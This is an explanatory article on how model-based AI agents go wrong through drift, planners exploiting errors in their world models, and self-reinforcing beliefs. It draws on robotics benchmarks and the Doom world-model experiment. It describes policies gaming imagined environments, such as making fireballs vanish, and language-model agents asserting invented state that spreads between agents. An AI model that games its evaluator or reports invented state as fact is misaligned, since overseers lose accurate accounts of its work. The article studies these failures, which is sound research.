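# Agents That Act on Their Own Imagined Futures: Model Exploitation, Drift and Self-Reinforcing Delusion

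## Imagined futures and how they mislead an agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot arm that sorts parcels, a program that plays a video game, or a language model that works through a computer terminal. Many agents forecast what would probably follow from each of several actions, then take the one whose forecast looks best. The idea predates such agents. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality, and World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the phrase "world model" back to him.

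An agent that acts on its own forecasts can go wrong in ways that a weather forecaster cannot. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and cannot affect the weather. The agent chooses which of its forecasts to act on, may go a long time without checking them, and often saves its conclusions where it will read them again.

### The loop and its vocabulary

An agent acts in a loop: its action changes the state of the world, it receives an observation, and the observation informs its next action. The state is a complete description of the world at one moment, down to every position and speed. As the AI company World Labs puts it, no agent ever sees the state directly. An agent gets only partial observations, such as a camera frame, a sensor reading, or the text of a webpage. It therefore holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state.

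The University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03*, a robotics lesson, works through an example of a robot facing a door. The robot starts with no information about whether the door is open, so its belief in "open" is 0.5. Its poor camera reports "open" 60% of the time when the door is open and 20% of the time when it is closed. The robot stands still and the camera reports "open". Multiplying each starting belief by the probability of that report gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for open and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for closed, so the belief in "open" becomes 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75.

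Then the robot pushes the door. It assumes that a push opens a closed door 80% of the time and leaves an open door open. Before it looks again, its predicted belief that the door is open rises from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.95. The camera reports "open" once more, and the belief ends at 0.983, as the University of Chicago solutions show. In this second round, the prediction added 0.20 to the belief and the observation added about 0.03.

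The assumption about pushes is a very small world model, which is a predictor of what the environment will do next, given its current state and an action. This one is hand-written, but most agents of interest learn theirs from data. People also use "world model" for video generators and physics engines, and World Labs calls it one of the most overloaded terms in the field. An imagined rollout is the sequence of predicted states produced by using each prediction as the input to the next.

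To choose between actions the robot also needs a score. A reward is a number that it receives after each step, say +10 for reaching a charger behind the door and −1 for every step it spends getting there. The return is the total reward over a sequence of steps, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about 35% of its value. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each situation, such as "drive through if the belief in 'open' is above 0.9". A planner is a procedure that compares possible action sequences by their predicted results and picks one.

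### What agents use imagination for

The most direct use of imagined futures is planning at the moment of action. The planner runs a rollout for each candidate action sequence, adds up the predicted rewards and keeps the sequence with the highest total. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes the usual precaution of carrying out only the first part of the chosen plan, observing the result and planning again. It also notes that a longer rollout shows later consequences but exposes the planner to more of the model's error.

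An agent can also learn from imagined experience that its world model generates. This approach goes back to Dyna, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton described in 1991 in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*. A Dyna agent alternates between real and hypothetical steps. After a real step, it updates its world model with what happened. In a hypothetical step, it picks a state and an action and uses the model to predict the next state and the reward. The agent learns from both kinds of step with the same rule, which adjusts the policy and the estimated value of each state.

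Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, tested this on a 6-by-9 maze with a single reward at the goal. The agent took 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps for every real one. With none, each trip through the maze taught it only one more step of the route, counting back from the goal. With 100, it had generally found the best path by its fourth trip. The maze was small enough for the agent to store every square in a table, so the numbers do not carry over to a robot, but the reason for the speed-up does. Imagined steps carry what the agent learns from one real success back to all the states that lead to it. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, later trained a game-playing policy entirely inside a learned model of the game, then moved it to the real one.

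Language models have brought a third use. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model reads the current state and a proposed action, then writes out the result it predicts, such as the next webpage, the terminal's output or a web service's reply. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) explains that this suits agents that call software tools because each call changes state the agent cannot see, so predicting the outcome before committing to the call is useful. Often the same model writes the prediction and then reads it when choosing an action, which is called self-simulation. A web agent called WebDreamer raised its success rate from 26.0% to 37.0% this way. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) cites this result but argues that accurate prediction did not cause the improvement.

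An agent's predictions about the results of its actions are often wrong, even after training aimed at improving them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that had to repair a mail server. After training as a world model, it correctly predicted that its first idea would fail, because the server rejects unknown recipients before it consults the routing table, and it changed a different setting instead. Across terminal tasks, the same training raised the accuracy of such predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%, which still left more than one in five wrong.

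Agents rely on imagined futures despite the risk of error mostly because trying everything for real is worse. Collecting real robot data takes operator time, and someone has to reset the scene after every attempt, as *Physical AI* points out. Some situations are too dangerous to stage. In machine-learning work, where testing one idea can take hours, Li and colleagues describe a system that predicts which of two candidate solutions will do better and runs only that one. Predicting first matters most when actions are irreversible and destructive, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

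### Three ways to be wrong about a door

Suppose now that the door is locked, but the robot's model can only represent it as "open" or "closed". This problem is common. *Physical AI* gives the example of a drawer that looks the same whether or not it is latched, but responds quite differently to the same pull.

**Drift** is the widening gap between what an agent believes and what is true while it acts or predicts open loop, meaning without using new observations. (In closed loop, each new observation helps to choose the next action.) Suppose the robot is carrying a box that blocks its camera. As it pushes the door three times, its belief in "open" rises from 0.75 to 0.95, then 0.99, then 0.998, although the door has not moved. The robot has applied a slightly wrong rule repeatedly, without any optimiser searching for a pleasing answer. Inside an imagined rollout, the same process is called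 compounding error, since each prediction starts from the mistakes of the one before. Li and colleagues use the term "hallucination drift" for the version that occurs when a language model stands in for an environment. As the agent reaches states that were not in the simulator's training, the simulator's replies diverge from those of any real environment.

**Model exploitation.** Suppose the robot has a clear camera, a learned model of pushing, and a planner that scores a thousand pushes at different spots and strengths. The model is about right for most of them, but a few lie outside anything in its training data. For one of these, a hard shove beside the hinges, the model happens to predict that the door always opens. The planner will find that shove because it searches for the highest score.

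An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted score tends to overestimate that action, even when the model's errors average zero. If ten actions are equally good, the model's score for each might be one point too high or one point too low, with equal chance and independently of the others. The top score is then too high unless all ten are too low, which happens once in 1,024 times, so its expected error is about +0.998. With two actions, it would be +0.5. Searching over more actions therefore makes the forecast that the agent acts on less reliable, even though no individual forecast has become less accurate.

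Real models' errors are seldom balanced, either. *Physical AI* observes that a model trained on demonstrations rarely sees a failure and so tends to predict success, which leaves a whole region where its errors make plans look better than they are. Ha and Schmidhuber saw a policy exploit such errors in their game, where it learned movements that stopped the imagined monsters from ever shooting a fireball.

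**Self-reinforcing belief.** This time the robot looks once, gets the reading "open", and writes "door open" in its log. Its belief that the door is open is now 0.75, which is justified. Later it reads the log and counts its own entry as a new sighting. An "open" reading is three times as likely from an open door as from a closed one, so each one the robot counts triples the odds that the door is open. Rereading the entry once raises the belief to 0.90, and rereading it again raises it to 0.964, even though the robot has no new information about the door.

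Agents built on language models are especially prone to this because they read back nearly everything they write. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, has a category for invented state, such as an agent's statement that a file exists when nobody created it. Once that statement is in the agent's context, little distinguishes it from a real file system report. Invented claims can also spread between agents. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how one agent's invented claim can enter the contexts of neighbouring agents, pass for supporting evidence, and gain credibility through repetition until all of them agree. Agreement among one model's repeated answers to the same question has the same weakness, because the answers share a source.

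Drift, exploitation and self-reinforcement are worth distinguishing because different things make them worse. Drift grows with the time between observations. Exploitation grows with the amount of search, and can spoil even a one-step plan that starts from a perfectly known state. Self-reinforcement grows as the agent rereads its own output, and can happen without a planner or a long gap between observations.

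Model exploitation, drift and self-reinforcing delusion tend to occur together in practice. The planner chooses to shove the door at its hinge because the world model wrongly predicts that this will open it. The box blocks the camera, so the robot grows more confident that the door is open without any observation to correct it, and it writes "door open" in the log. The next morning, the planner reads the log and routes every delivery through that door. If engineers then retrain the world model on the log, the false entry becomes a training example of a successful hinge shove and reinforces the original error.

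### Re-anchoring

Re-anchoring means replacing predicted or remembered content with fresh observation. It takes four forms, according to where the stale content sits.

The simplest remedy is to **observe the state again**. For the robot with the box, that means putting the box down and looking. Timing matters because the stronger the belief has become, the more readings it takes to reverse it. Each "closed" reading halves the odds that the door is open, so two in a row are enough to bring a belief of 0.75 below one half, while a belief of 0.998 takes nine.

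A planner or a learning policy can also **restart its rollouts from real states**, so that errors in one rollout do not carry over into the next. Dyna did something close to this from the beginning. Sutton describes its planning as a series of shallow searches, each typically one move deep, which gives prediction errors few steps over which to accumulate.

Neither of these repairs the model, and a bad enough model can produce false beliefs despite good observations. Suppose the robot at the locked door has a clear camera and looks after every push, and the camera reads "closed" each time, as it usually would. The robot's belief that the door is open still rises from 0.75 to 0.905, then 0.963, then 0.985. The arithmetic is correct, but the model treats every push as a fresh 80% chance of success, and the camera isn't reliable enough to outweigh that. The robot needs a model in which a door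 that has resisted two pushes will probably resist a third.

The third form is therefore to **retrain the model on new data**. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber recommend a repeated cycle of acting in the real environment, recording what happens, refitting the model and improving the policy inside it. But the agent's own policy determines which data it collects, so some errors are more likely to be corrected than others. Sutton's maze experiments show this. In one, he blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. An early version of Dyna got stuck, but two later versions reliably found the new route after about 800 steps, because they ran into the barrier and learned that their model was out of date. In the other experiment, he opened a shortcut and left the old path usable. The only version that found the shortcut was the one with a bonus for trying actions it had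 not tried for a long time. An agent will try an action that it wrongly expects to succeed, and can learn from the failure, but it has no reason to try one that it wrongly expects to yield nothing. The bonus slightly lowered the rate of reward for as long as the maze stayed the same.

The last form is to **check stored beliefs against their source**. If the robot's log had recorded "camera, one reading, 9:02" instead of "door open", rereading the entry would not have counted as new evidence, and an entry marked "predicted after push" would have shown that the belief still needed checking. *EvoBelief* (2026) presents a language-model agent that works in a similar way. The underlying model stays fixed, and the agent keeps an external set of beliefs about how its environment works, each linked to its evidence, which it can test and revise. In the paper's example, an agent has to analyse a chemical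 that may break down when heated. It tests how the compound's stability depends on temperature, stores the resulting limit as a belief, and then chooses liquid chromatography over gas chromatography, which runs too hot.

Some forms of repair take much more effort than others. Glancing at a door takes almost none, while retraining a network takes new data, computing power and a check that old skills have survived. *Physical AI* therefore suggests gathering fresh evidence to correct a single wrong belief, re-estimating a few physical parameters when a discrepancy keeps recurring, and retraining on new data when the model lacks a mechanism altogether. The lock missing from the model belongs in the last group, though to the agent the problem looks at first like a door that needs another push.

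## Measuring how fast predictions depart from reality

Developers of an agent of this kind have to decide how many steps of prediction to trust before the agent takes a new observation. They usually find out with an open-loop test. They record every state (or camera frame) and every action in some real runs, and keep these runs out of the model's training data. The model receives the true first state of a run and the true actions in order, and produces an imagined rollout with no further observations. The developers then compare each predicted state with the recorded one and plot the average error against the number of steps. The slope of the curve shows how fast the predictions drift from reality.

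A one-step test uses the same recordings but gives the model the true state before every prediction. It is simpler, but it doesn't show how errors accumulate. Suppose a model of a rolling cart always predicts 1 cm too much movement per step. Its one-step error is 1 cm, but after 20 steps without being given the true state, its prediction is off by 20 cm. If another model's 1 cm errors fall forwards or backwards at random, its one-step error is also 1 cm, but the errors partly cancel, and its typical error after 20 steps is about 4.5 cm.

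In a closed-loop test, the policy chooses each action from the latest predicted frame instead of following recorded actions, and the model then predicts the next frame. The imagined and real runs soon contain different actions, so testers compare outcomes such as success rates instead of matching frames. This is closer to how engineers use world models to try out a robot policy before risking hardware, but it makes faults harder to locate. If the imagined robot drops a cup that the real one held, the model may have predicted the drop wrongly, or an earlier bad frame may have led the policy to choose a worse grip.

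Replay can mislead when the world is partly random, because even a perfect model will disagree with half the recordings of a coin toss. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives an example in which a wrong model scores better than the right one. An agent lands at random in state A or state C. In A, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0, while in C the rewards are reversed. The correct model also picks A or C at random, so it predicts the wrong reward half the time, and its average squared error is 1/2. A wrong model that always predicts a state B, where either direction gives 1/2, has an error of only 1/4. But an agent that can tell A from C can get a reward of 1 every time, while the wrong model predicts only 1/2.

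One safeguard is to run the real system twice from the same start with the same actions and measure how much the two runs differ. In Jiang's example, they differ by 1/2, which is also the correct model's error. A model whose error against the recordings is smaller than this difference is probably blending several outcomes into one that never happens.

### How quickly a small error can grow

The simulation lemma, which goes back to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002, bounds the effect that a small one-step error can have over many steps. The error can be measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all states. If pushing a closed door opens it 79% of the time and the model predicts 80%, the distance is 0.01.

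Suppose that the model's one-step error, in total variation, is at most δ for every state and action. Write D(t) for the distance between the true and predicted distributions after t steps under the same policy. Both start from the same state, so D(0) = 0. At each step, the model inherits the gap that already exists, and applying one transition rule to two distributions can't push them further apart. But the model's rule differs slightly from the world's, which adds at most δ. Therefore

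D(t + 1) ≤ D(t) + δ, and so D(t) ≤ tδ.

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a distance of D changes the expected reward at that step by at most D. The first reward comes before any prediction, so over H steps the total error in the return (undiscounted, and with the reward rule known) is at most

δ × (0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = δH(H − 1)/2.

With δ = 0.01, that is 0.01 × 45 = 0.45 out of a possible 10 over ten steps, and 0.01 × 4,950 = 49.5 out of a possible 100 over a hundred steps. Even if a model is 99% right at each step, its estimate of a hundred-step plan's value could be off by about half the maximum reward.

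This version of the bound is looser than necessary. With δ = 0.01, tδ passes 1 after a hundred steps, although no probability can be wrong by more than 1. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) instead bounds the error by tracking how much the two distributions still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap remains after each step, so the distance after t steps is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^t. The totals are then about 0.44 over ten steps and 36.6 over a hundred.

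Errors can get that large. In Lobel and Parr's example, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. The model is the same except that at each step the agent has a small chance, say 1%, of falling into a state that gives no reward and has no exit. Over 100 steps, the real return is 100 and the predicted return is about 63.4.

Still, this example is a worst case, because every error points the same way, affects the reward as much as possible, and is never undone. In most environments, some errors cancel, some don't affect the reward, and some disappear on their own. If a model puts a ball in the wrong place in a bowl, for example, the error disappears once the ball rolls to the bottom. The bound is useful mainly for setting limits, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns it into a formula for a safe planning horizon.

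### Why practice can be worse than the theory

Many practitioners regard compounding error as the main weakness of learned models, but Jiang points out that the theory doesn't obviously support them. As a share of the largest possible return, the lemma's error bound grows only in proportion to the horizon, from 4.5% at ten steps to 49.5% at a hundred. Almost no method that learns from single steps can be guaranteed to do better. Popular methods that learn the value of actions directly, without a world model, often have worse error bounds, which grow with the square of the horizon.

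His explanation is that practitioners usually minimise a different one-step error from the one in the lemma. The lemma requires a small total variation distance, which in theory comes from training a model to assign probabilities to next states and make the recorded states as probable as possible. In practice, many models output a single next state and are trained to reduce its squared distance from the recorded one. Suppose such a model predicts that a cup will stop at 30.0 cm and it stops at 30.1 cm. The squared error is tiny, but the model has given probability 1 to a state that did not occur and probability 0 to the state that did. The total variation distance is therefore 1, the maximum, and the lemma guarantees nothing.

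Such models can still work where the task is smooth, meaning that nearby states have similar values. If the value changes by at most L for each unit of distance, a prediction that is off by d misjudges the value by at most L × d. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for steering an arm through empty space, but it fails when an error of a centimetre can make the fingers miss a cup.

Jiang also cites experiments published by Erik Talvitie in 2017, where models trained on raw pixels easily produced "illegal" images that the real system could never generate. A model has no training data on what follows an impossible state, so its next prediction is little better than a guess. All this suggests that robot world models should predict free movement well and contact badly, and replay tests show roughly this pattern.

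### Replaying real robot runs

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, replayed real recordings through seven models that generate video from low-level movement commands. Their 335 test runs cover human hands and two kinds of robot performing four tasks: picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Most runs last about two minutes and contain several attempts, of which about 40% fail. Each model receives the first frame and the full list of recorded commands.

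A separate vision-language model then checks whether the predicted frame at the end of each attempt fits a description of what actually happened, such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper". Two other measures compare the positions and appearance of the arm and object with those in the recording. The overall score, out of 100, is the average of all three measures. When 119 people compared pairs of predictions, their choices agreed with the benchmark's measures about nine times out of ten.

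The generated videos often look right but get the outcome wrong. In one fruit-picking run, the real gripper missed the fruit, but the predicted one picked it up. Over the first thirty seconds, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for keeping the robot arm in the right place but only 45.4 for the object the arm was handling, and every other model had the same kind of gap. The arm goes more or less where the commands send it, but the object's path depends on contact, which the commands don't describe. In a drawer-closing run, one predicted arm stayed close to the real one throughout, but the predicted drawer stayed open after the real robot had shut it.

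All five models tested on the AgiBot G2 robot got worse over longer runs, though at very different rates:

| Model | Score, first 30 seconds | Score, whole run |
|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 |

The order of the four models below GE-Sim 2.0 reverses completely. Some of the gaps are within the margin of error, but Cosmos 3's fall from second place doesn't depend on a single choice of cut-off. It stayed ahead of the other three until 60 seconds, and IRASim overtook it at 70 seconds. An engineer who used half-minute clips to choose among these four would have made a poor choice for a two-minute task.

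It is less clear why GE-Sim 2.0 holds up so well. It receives the robot's movements as maps aligned with the image's pixels, which may help, but its developers also pretrained it on an earlier robot from the same family. Duan and colleagues don't claim to have separated the two explanations. Its lead over the next best model in the first thirty seconds was smaller on the other robot, the YAM, at 6.6 points rather than 19.9.

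The measured speed of drift also depends on the metric. On the human-hand runs, a model called JointControlVideo scored 55.5 for correct outcomes in the first thirty seconds and 56.3 over whole runs, but its score for the positions of hands and objects was 57.2 in the first thirty seconds and only 23.8 over whole runs. The relevant score depends on whether the agent needs to predict outcomes or positions.

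### Errors that change the decision

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, studied this in a small grid world where they could choose exactly where to place errors. An agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that describe the state, six cover the agent, the key and the door, and six cover distractions, such as a colour marker and a wandering object, that don't affect the task. The researchers made 48 models by adding different amounts of noise to the true rules, and trained seven more from data.

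They then ran the open-loop test for ten steps and scored it two ways. Total error is the squared error averaged over all twelve numbers. Decision-relevant error counts only the six that matter and gives more weight to those with a larger effect on the best achievable return. Finally, a planner used each model to act in the true grid world, choosing one move at a time and taking a new observation after each.

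Total error was only weakly related to the planner's success, with a rank correlation of −0.25 (−1 would mean that more error always went with less success). For decision-relevant error, the correlation was −0.84. Two of the models had almost identical total errors, 0.151 and 0.152, but the planner reached the goal 97% of the time with one, whose noise was all in the distractions, and 37% of the time with the other.

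Whether an error matters depends on the task as well as the world. In a second task, the colour marker showed which of two goals was safe and which was a hazard. A model with a noisy colour marker had done as well as any in the original task, but in this one its success rate fell from 97% to 82%.

Much of this result follows from the experiment's design, because the planner never reads the distractions and noise in them couldn't have hurt it. Neither measure reliably ranked the seven models trained from data, which are closer to what engineers use. The model with the lowest decision-relevant error was trained without the distractions, but it succeeded only 4% of the time because its rollouts drifted away from anything in its training data. Measuring decision-relevant error also requires knowing in advance which parts of the state matter, and the researchers' attempt to estimate that from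 data failed.

One model had small average errors but failed because it mispredicted a rare event. It had learned from 12,000 random moves, which included very few key pickups. At the moment of pickup, when the value for "carrying the key" should be 1, it predicted 0.19, below the 0.5 needed to open the door. The model therefore predicted that every route through the door would fail, and the agent did not reach the goal in any run. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring error separately at the events that decide a task. When they gave pickups and door openings extra weight in training, they got their best learned model, with 79% success.

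For a driving agent, an equivalent test might be whether its predictions still contain the obstacle ahead. In *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and Nam trained a small classifier to detect obstacles from the internal state of a world model in a driving simulator. On states that the model had updated with real observations, the classifier ranked a random obstacle case above a random clear one 85% of the time. On imagined states, that figure fell steadily to 71% over 15 steps; guessing would give 50%. They trained the world model only once, so the exact rate of decline may differ even if the same model is trained again.

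In the household text game that Chen and Chen used, a language model agent chose better actions when its predictions were right about whether each action would work. Being right about which objects an action would reveal made little or no difference.

### When the policy reacts to the predictions

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, ran closed-loop tests on seven world models, including three from the replay benchmark. They started the same policy from the same scene in a reference environment and in each model's generated video, and compared how it failed. Most of their evidence comes from RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots, with 20 tasks, five policies and 50 reference runs for each combination. They also repeated the reference runs to see how much results differ by chance.

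Engineers often use a world model to find out which of several policies is best. The estimates from DW05, the strongest model at this, had a correlation of 0.597 with the policies' success rates in the simulator, while repeated simulator runs reached 0.942. The correlation for where in the task each policy tended to fail was only 0.052 for DW05, compared with 0.903 for the repeat runs. Each correlation compares only five policies, so the figure for any one task is unreliable. But these figures are averages over many tasks, and the repeat runs show that five policies are enough to get a strong correlation when the simulation is faithful.

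In a task where a robot had to arrange blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of simulator runs and while placing it in 16%. In the runs DreamDojo generated, the policy failed while grasping the block in 6% and while placing it in 46%. A team relying on the generated runs would have worked on placing, although the policy failed more often at grasping in the simulator.

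The models also mispredicted how the policies would fail. Zhang and colleagues distinguish planning failures, such as reaching for the basket instead of the cloth, from execution failures, such as dropping the cloth. The models' predicted rates of these failures were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average, compared with a difference of 6.1 points between two sets of simulator runs.

The last test used 60 pairs of similar scenes near the limit of what a policy could handle. In each pair, a small change to an object's position, angle or size altered the policy's success rate by at least 30 percentage points. The world models underestimated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%). When a bottle turned from −60° to −80°, for example, one policy's success rate in the simulator fell from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted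 a drop of only 20 points.

Choosing pairs for their large differences can exaggerate those differences, because some are partly due to chance. But the researchers remeasured the pairs with fresh random seeds, and the repeat simulator runs agreed on the size of the change to within about two points on average, so the abrupt changes were real and the models had smoothed them out.

### Why predictions lean towards success

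*Physical AI* attributes models' bias towards success to training on demonstrations. Suppose that 95 of every 100 grasps in a model's training data succeed, and that the five failures differ from the rest by a centimetre or so. A model that ignores the centimetre and always predicts success will be right 95% of the time, and so few failures give it little to learn the difference from. Replaying held-out demonstrations won't expose the problem, because they contain just as few failures. On recordings like those of Duan and colleagues, where about 40% of attempts fail, the same model would be wrong about 40% of the time. Their training set for the AgiBot robot included about 20% failed or clumsy attempts, so that models could learn what bad actions lead to.

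A world model can predict success even when its instruction explicitly describes a failure. *MiraBench* (2026), a test of robot world models, calls the tendency to predict success "optimism bias". In one of its cases, the instruction specified that a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the video model produced a clean video of the robot lifting it. A policy that trains inside such a model can earn reward for grasps that would fail in reality.

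*Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) reports that when a robot's contact with an object went wrong, pretrained robot models barely outperformed a predictor that assumes nothing will move. The researchers took successful grasps, shifted or rotated them slightly or changed when the gripper closed, and simulated the results, producing 62,000 examples across 96 objects. Training on these cut the error in predicted object positions by 28.2%, and by 35.0% for objects that had not appeared in that training. The error in predicting how the results of two actions would differ, a comparison that a planner has to make, fell by 43.3%.

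Success-heavy data doesn't always have this effect. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a model, Prophet, whose fine-tuning on one dataset used only successful demonstrations. Prophet still generated believable failures, in which the arm stopped short of its target or drifted away after touching it. However, a model that can generate realistic failures may still predict success for a particular action that fails.

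The kind of failure in the training data seems to matter as much as the number. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) also altered successful actions and ran each altered version in simulation or on hardware to check whether it failed. After training on the results, the rate of over-optimistic predictions on 484 held-out failures fell from 80% to between 30% and 43% across four models. On a physical arm, the share of failures that the model predicted would succeed fell from 90% to 33%. Training on the altered actions also led the model's predictions to separate successes from failures by 0.124 on a value scale, compared with only 0.014 after training on the same number of failures that a policy had produced by itself. The likely reason is that an altered action that fails differs from a successful one only in the detail that caused the failure, while a policy's own failures differ in many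 ways at once.

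## Testing whether a planner exploits its model's errors

A replay test measures a model's errors on actions that the planner didn't choose. A planner picks plans that the model scores well, so the model's errors on those plans matter most. The survey *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model". To find out how much harm these errors do, developers have to let the planner search, carry out the plans it picks, and compare the results with the model's predictions.

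### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

When plans are equally good, the one with the highest score is the one with the most favorable error. In the example of the ten actions, whose scores were each one point too high or too low, that error could never exceed one point. But if the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the winner's average error keeps growing with the number of plans. The winner's score is too high by an average of about 1.54 among 10 plans, 2.51 among 100 and 3.24 among 1,000.

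*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where a manager might estimate the value of several projects and pick the one with the highest estimate. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. It shrinks when one option is better than the others, because the highest estimate then often belongs to the best option. Smith and Winkler's corrected figures (2007) are 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. A planner is usually closer to the case of equally good options, because the leading candidates after a long search tend to be slight variations on one another.

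Disappointment doesn't lower the return if the plans are equally good. The curse starts to lower it when the model is less accurate about some plans than about others. Suppose one plan is worth 2 and the model predicts this exactly, while the other plans are worth 0 and the model's predictions for them have random errors as before. With 10 of these worthless plans, the chance that at least one is predicted to be worth more than 2 is 21%. With 100 the chance is 90%, and with 1,000 it is nearly 100%. The more worthless plans the planner considers, the more likely it is to pass over the good one.

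Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment. Before comparing the options, the analyst moves each estimate towards the typical value for such options, and moves noisier estimates further. In the example, this pulls the worthless plans' scores back towards 0 and leaves the reliable plan at 2. The adjustment depends on knowing how noisy each score is, which is hard to determine. Pessimistic training, which marks down outcomes whose predictions are uncertain, has the same problem.

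A model can overrate the plan its planner chooses by more than the bell-curve figures. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) proves an upper limit for a given spread of errors. If the errors on 256 plans have a standard deviation of 1, the model can overrate the winner, relative to the average plan, by as much as √255, or about 16. Independent normal errors would give about 2.8. The worst case occurs when the model is badly wrong about one plan and right about the other 255. If its error is the same on all 256, the planner's choice doesn't change. The risk therefore depends on how much the error varies between the plans being compared, and a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to that.

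### The monsters that stopped firing

Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment with the video game Doom is an early and unusually clear case. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent has to dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the agent's average score over 100 games is at least 750.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. These two networks replaced the game. A very small policy, with 1,088 parameters, then chose actions based on the compressed frame and the second network's internal memory. An evolutionary algorithm tried many versions of the policy inside the model and favoured those that survived longest.

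In early attempts, the policy found movements that stopped the monsters from firing in some imagined games. It could also move in ways that made a fireball vanish as it formed. Neither is possible in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for the failure. The policy's movements led to states unlike those in the random play that the model had learned from. The policy could also read the model's internal memory, which is a bit like letting a player see the game engine's variables. This made it easier to find movements that pushed the memory into a state that favored the policy.

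The remedy was to make the imagined game more random. The second network outputs several possible next frames with probabilities, and the simulation draws one of them. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is, usually by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. If the model gives a monster a 10% chance of firing, that chance stays at 10% when τ = 1, falls to 1.2% at 0.5 and to about three in ten billion at 0.1, and rises to 15.6% at 1.3.

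Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and played 100 real games with each. The ± figures show the spread of scores across games.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random moves scored 210 in the real game, more than the policy that scored best in the model. As the temperature rises, the score in the model falls steadily while the score in the real game climbs and then drops, so the model's scores alone are not enough to pick the right temperature.

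Some randomness helped because a trick that needs a precise response from the model stops working when the same move can lead to several different frames. Dodging still works, so the search turns to it. With too much randomness, fireballs swerve unpredictably and the agent sometimes dies even when it dodges carefully. Careful dodging then earns little more than careless dodging, so the search has little to learn from. The policy trained at 1.30 played more safely, with less variation between games, but it survived for less time on average.

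The failure at the two lowest temperatures differs from the vanishing fireballs. At 0.10, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so any policy would have scored close to 2,100 in the model. The large gap between model and game arose because the model was wrong for every policy, not because the search had found a loophole. A gap between predicted and actual return therefore shows exploitation only if it is larger for the policies the search prefers than for policies that nobody optimised.

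### When a model misranks two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation by ranking. Write J_model(π) for the expected return of a policy π according to the model, and J_real(π) for its expected return in reality. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_model(π) > J_model(π′) but J_real(π) < J_real(π′).

In Doom, π could be the policy that makes fireballs vanish and π′ one that dodges them. Only the order of the policies' predicted returns matters. A planner whose model halves every return would still choose the best policy, even though the predictions are badly wrong. But a model whose predicted returns are all within 1% of the truth is exploitable if it reverses the order of two policies whose true returns differ by less than that.

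The paper's main theorem is that exploitability is almost unavoidable when the set of available policies contains some policy and every small adjustment of its action probabilities. On such a set, any model is exploitable with respect to reality unless the pair is equivalent (both rank all the policies the same way) or trivial (one of them gives every policy the same return).

To see why, suppose a policy is a set of dials, one for each probability that can vary. Turning up dial x by one unit adds 1 to the return, both in the model and in reality. Turning up dial y by one unit adds 1 in the model but 3 in reality. If x goes up by 0.02 and y goes down by 0.01, the new policy's return is higher than the old one's in the model (0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01) but lower in reality (0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01).

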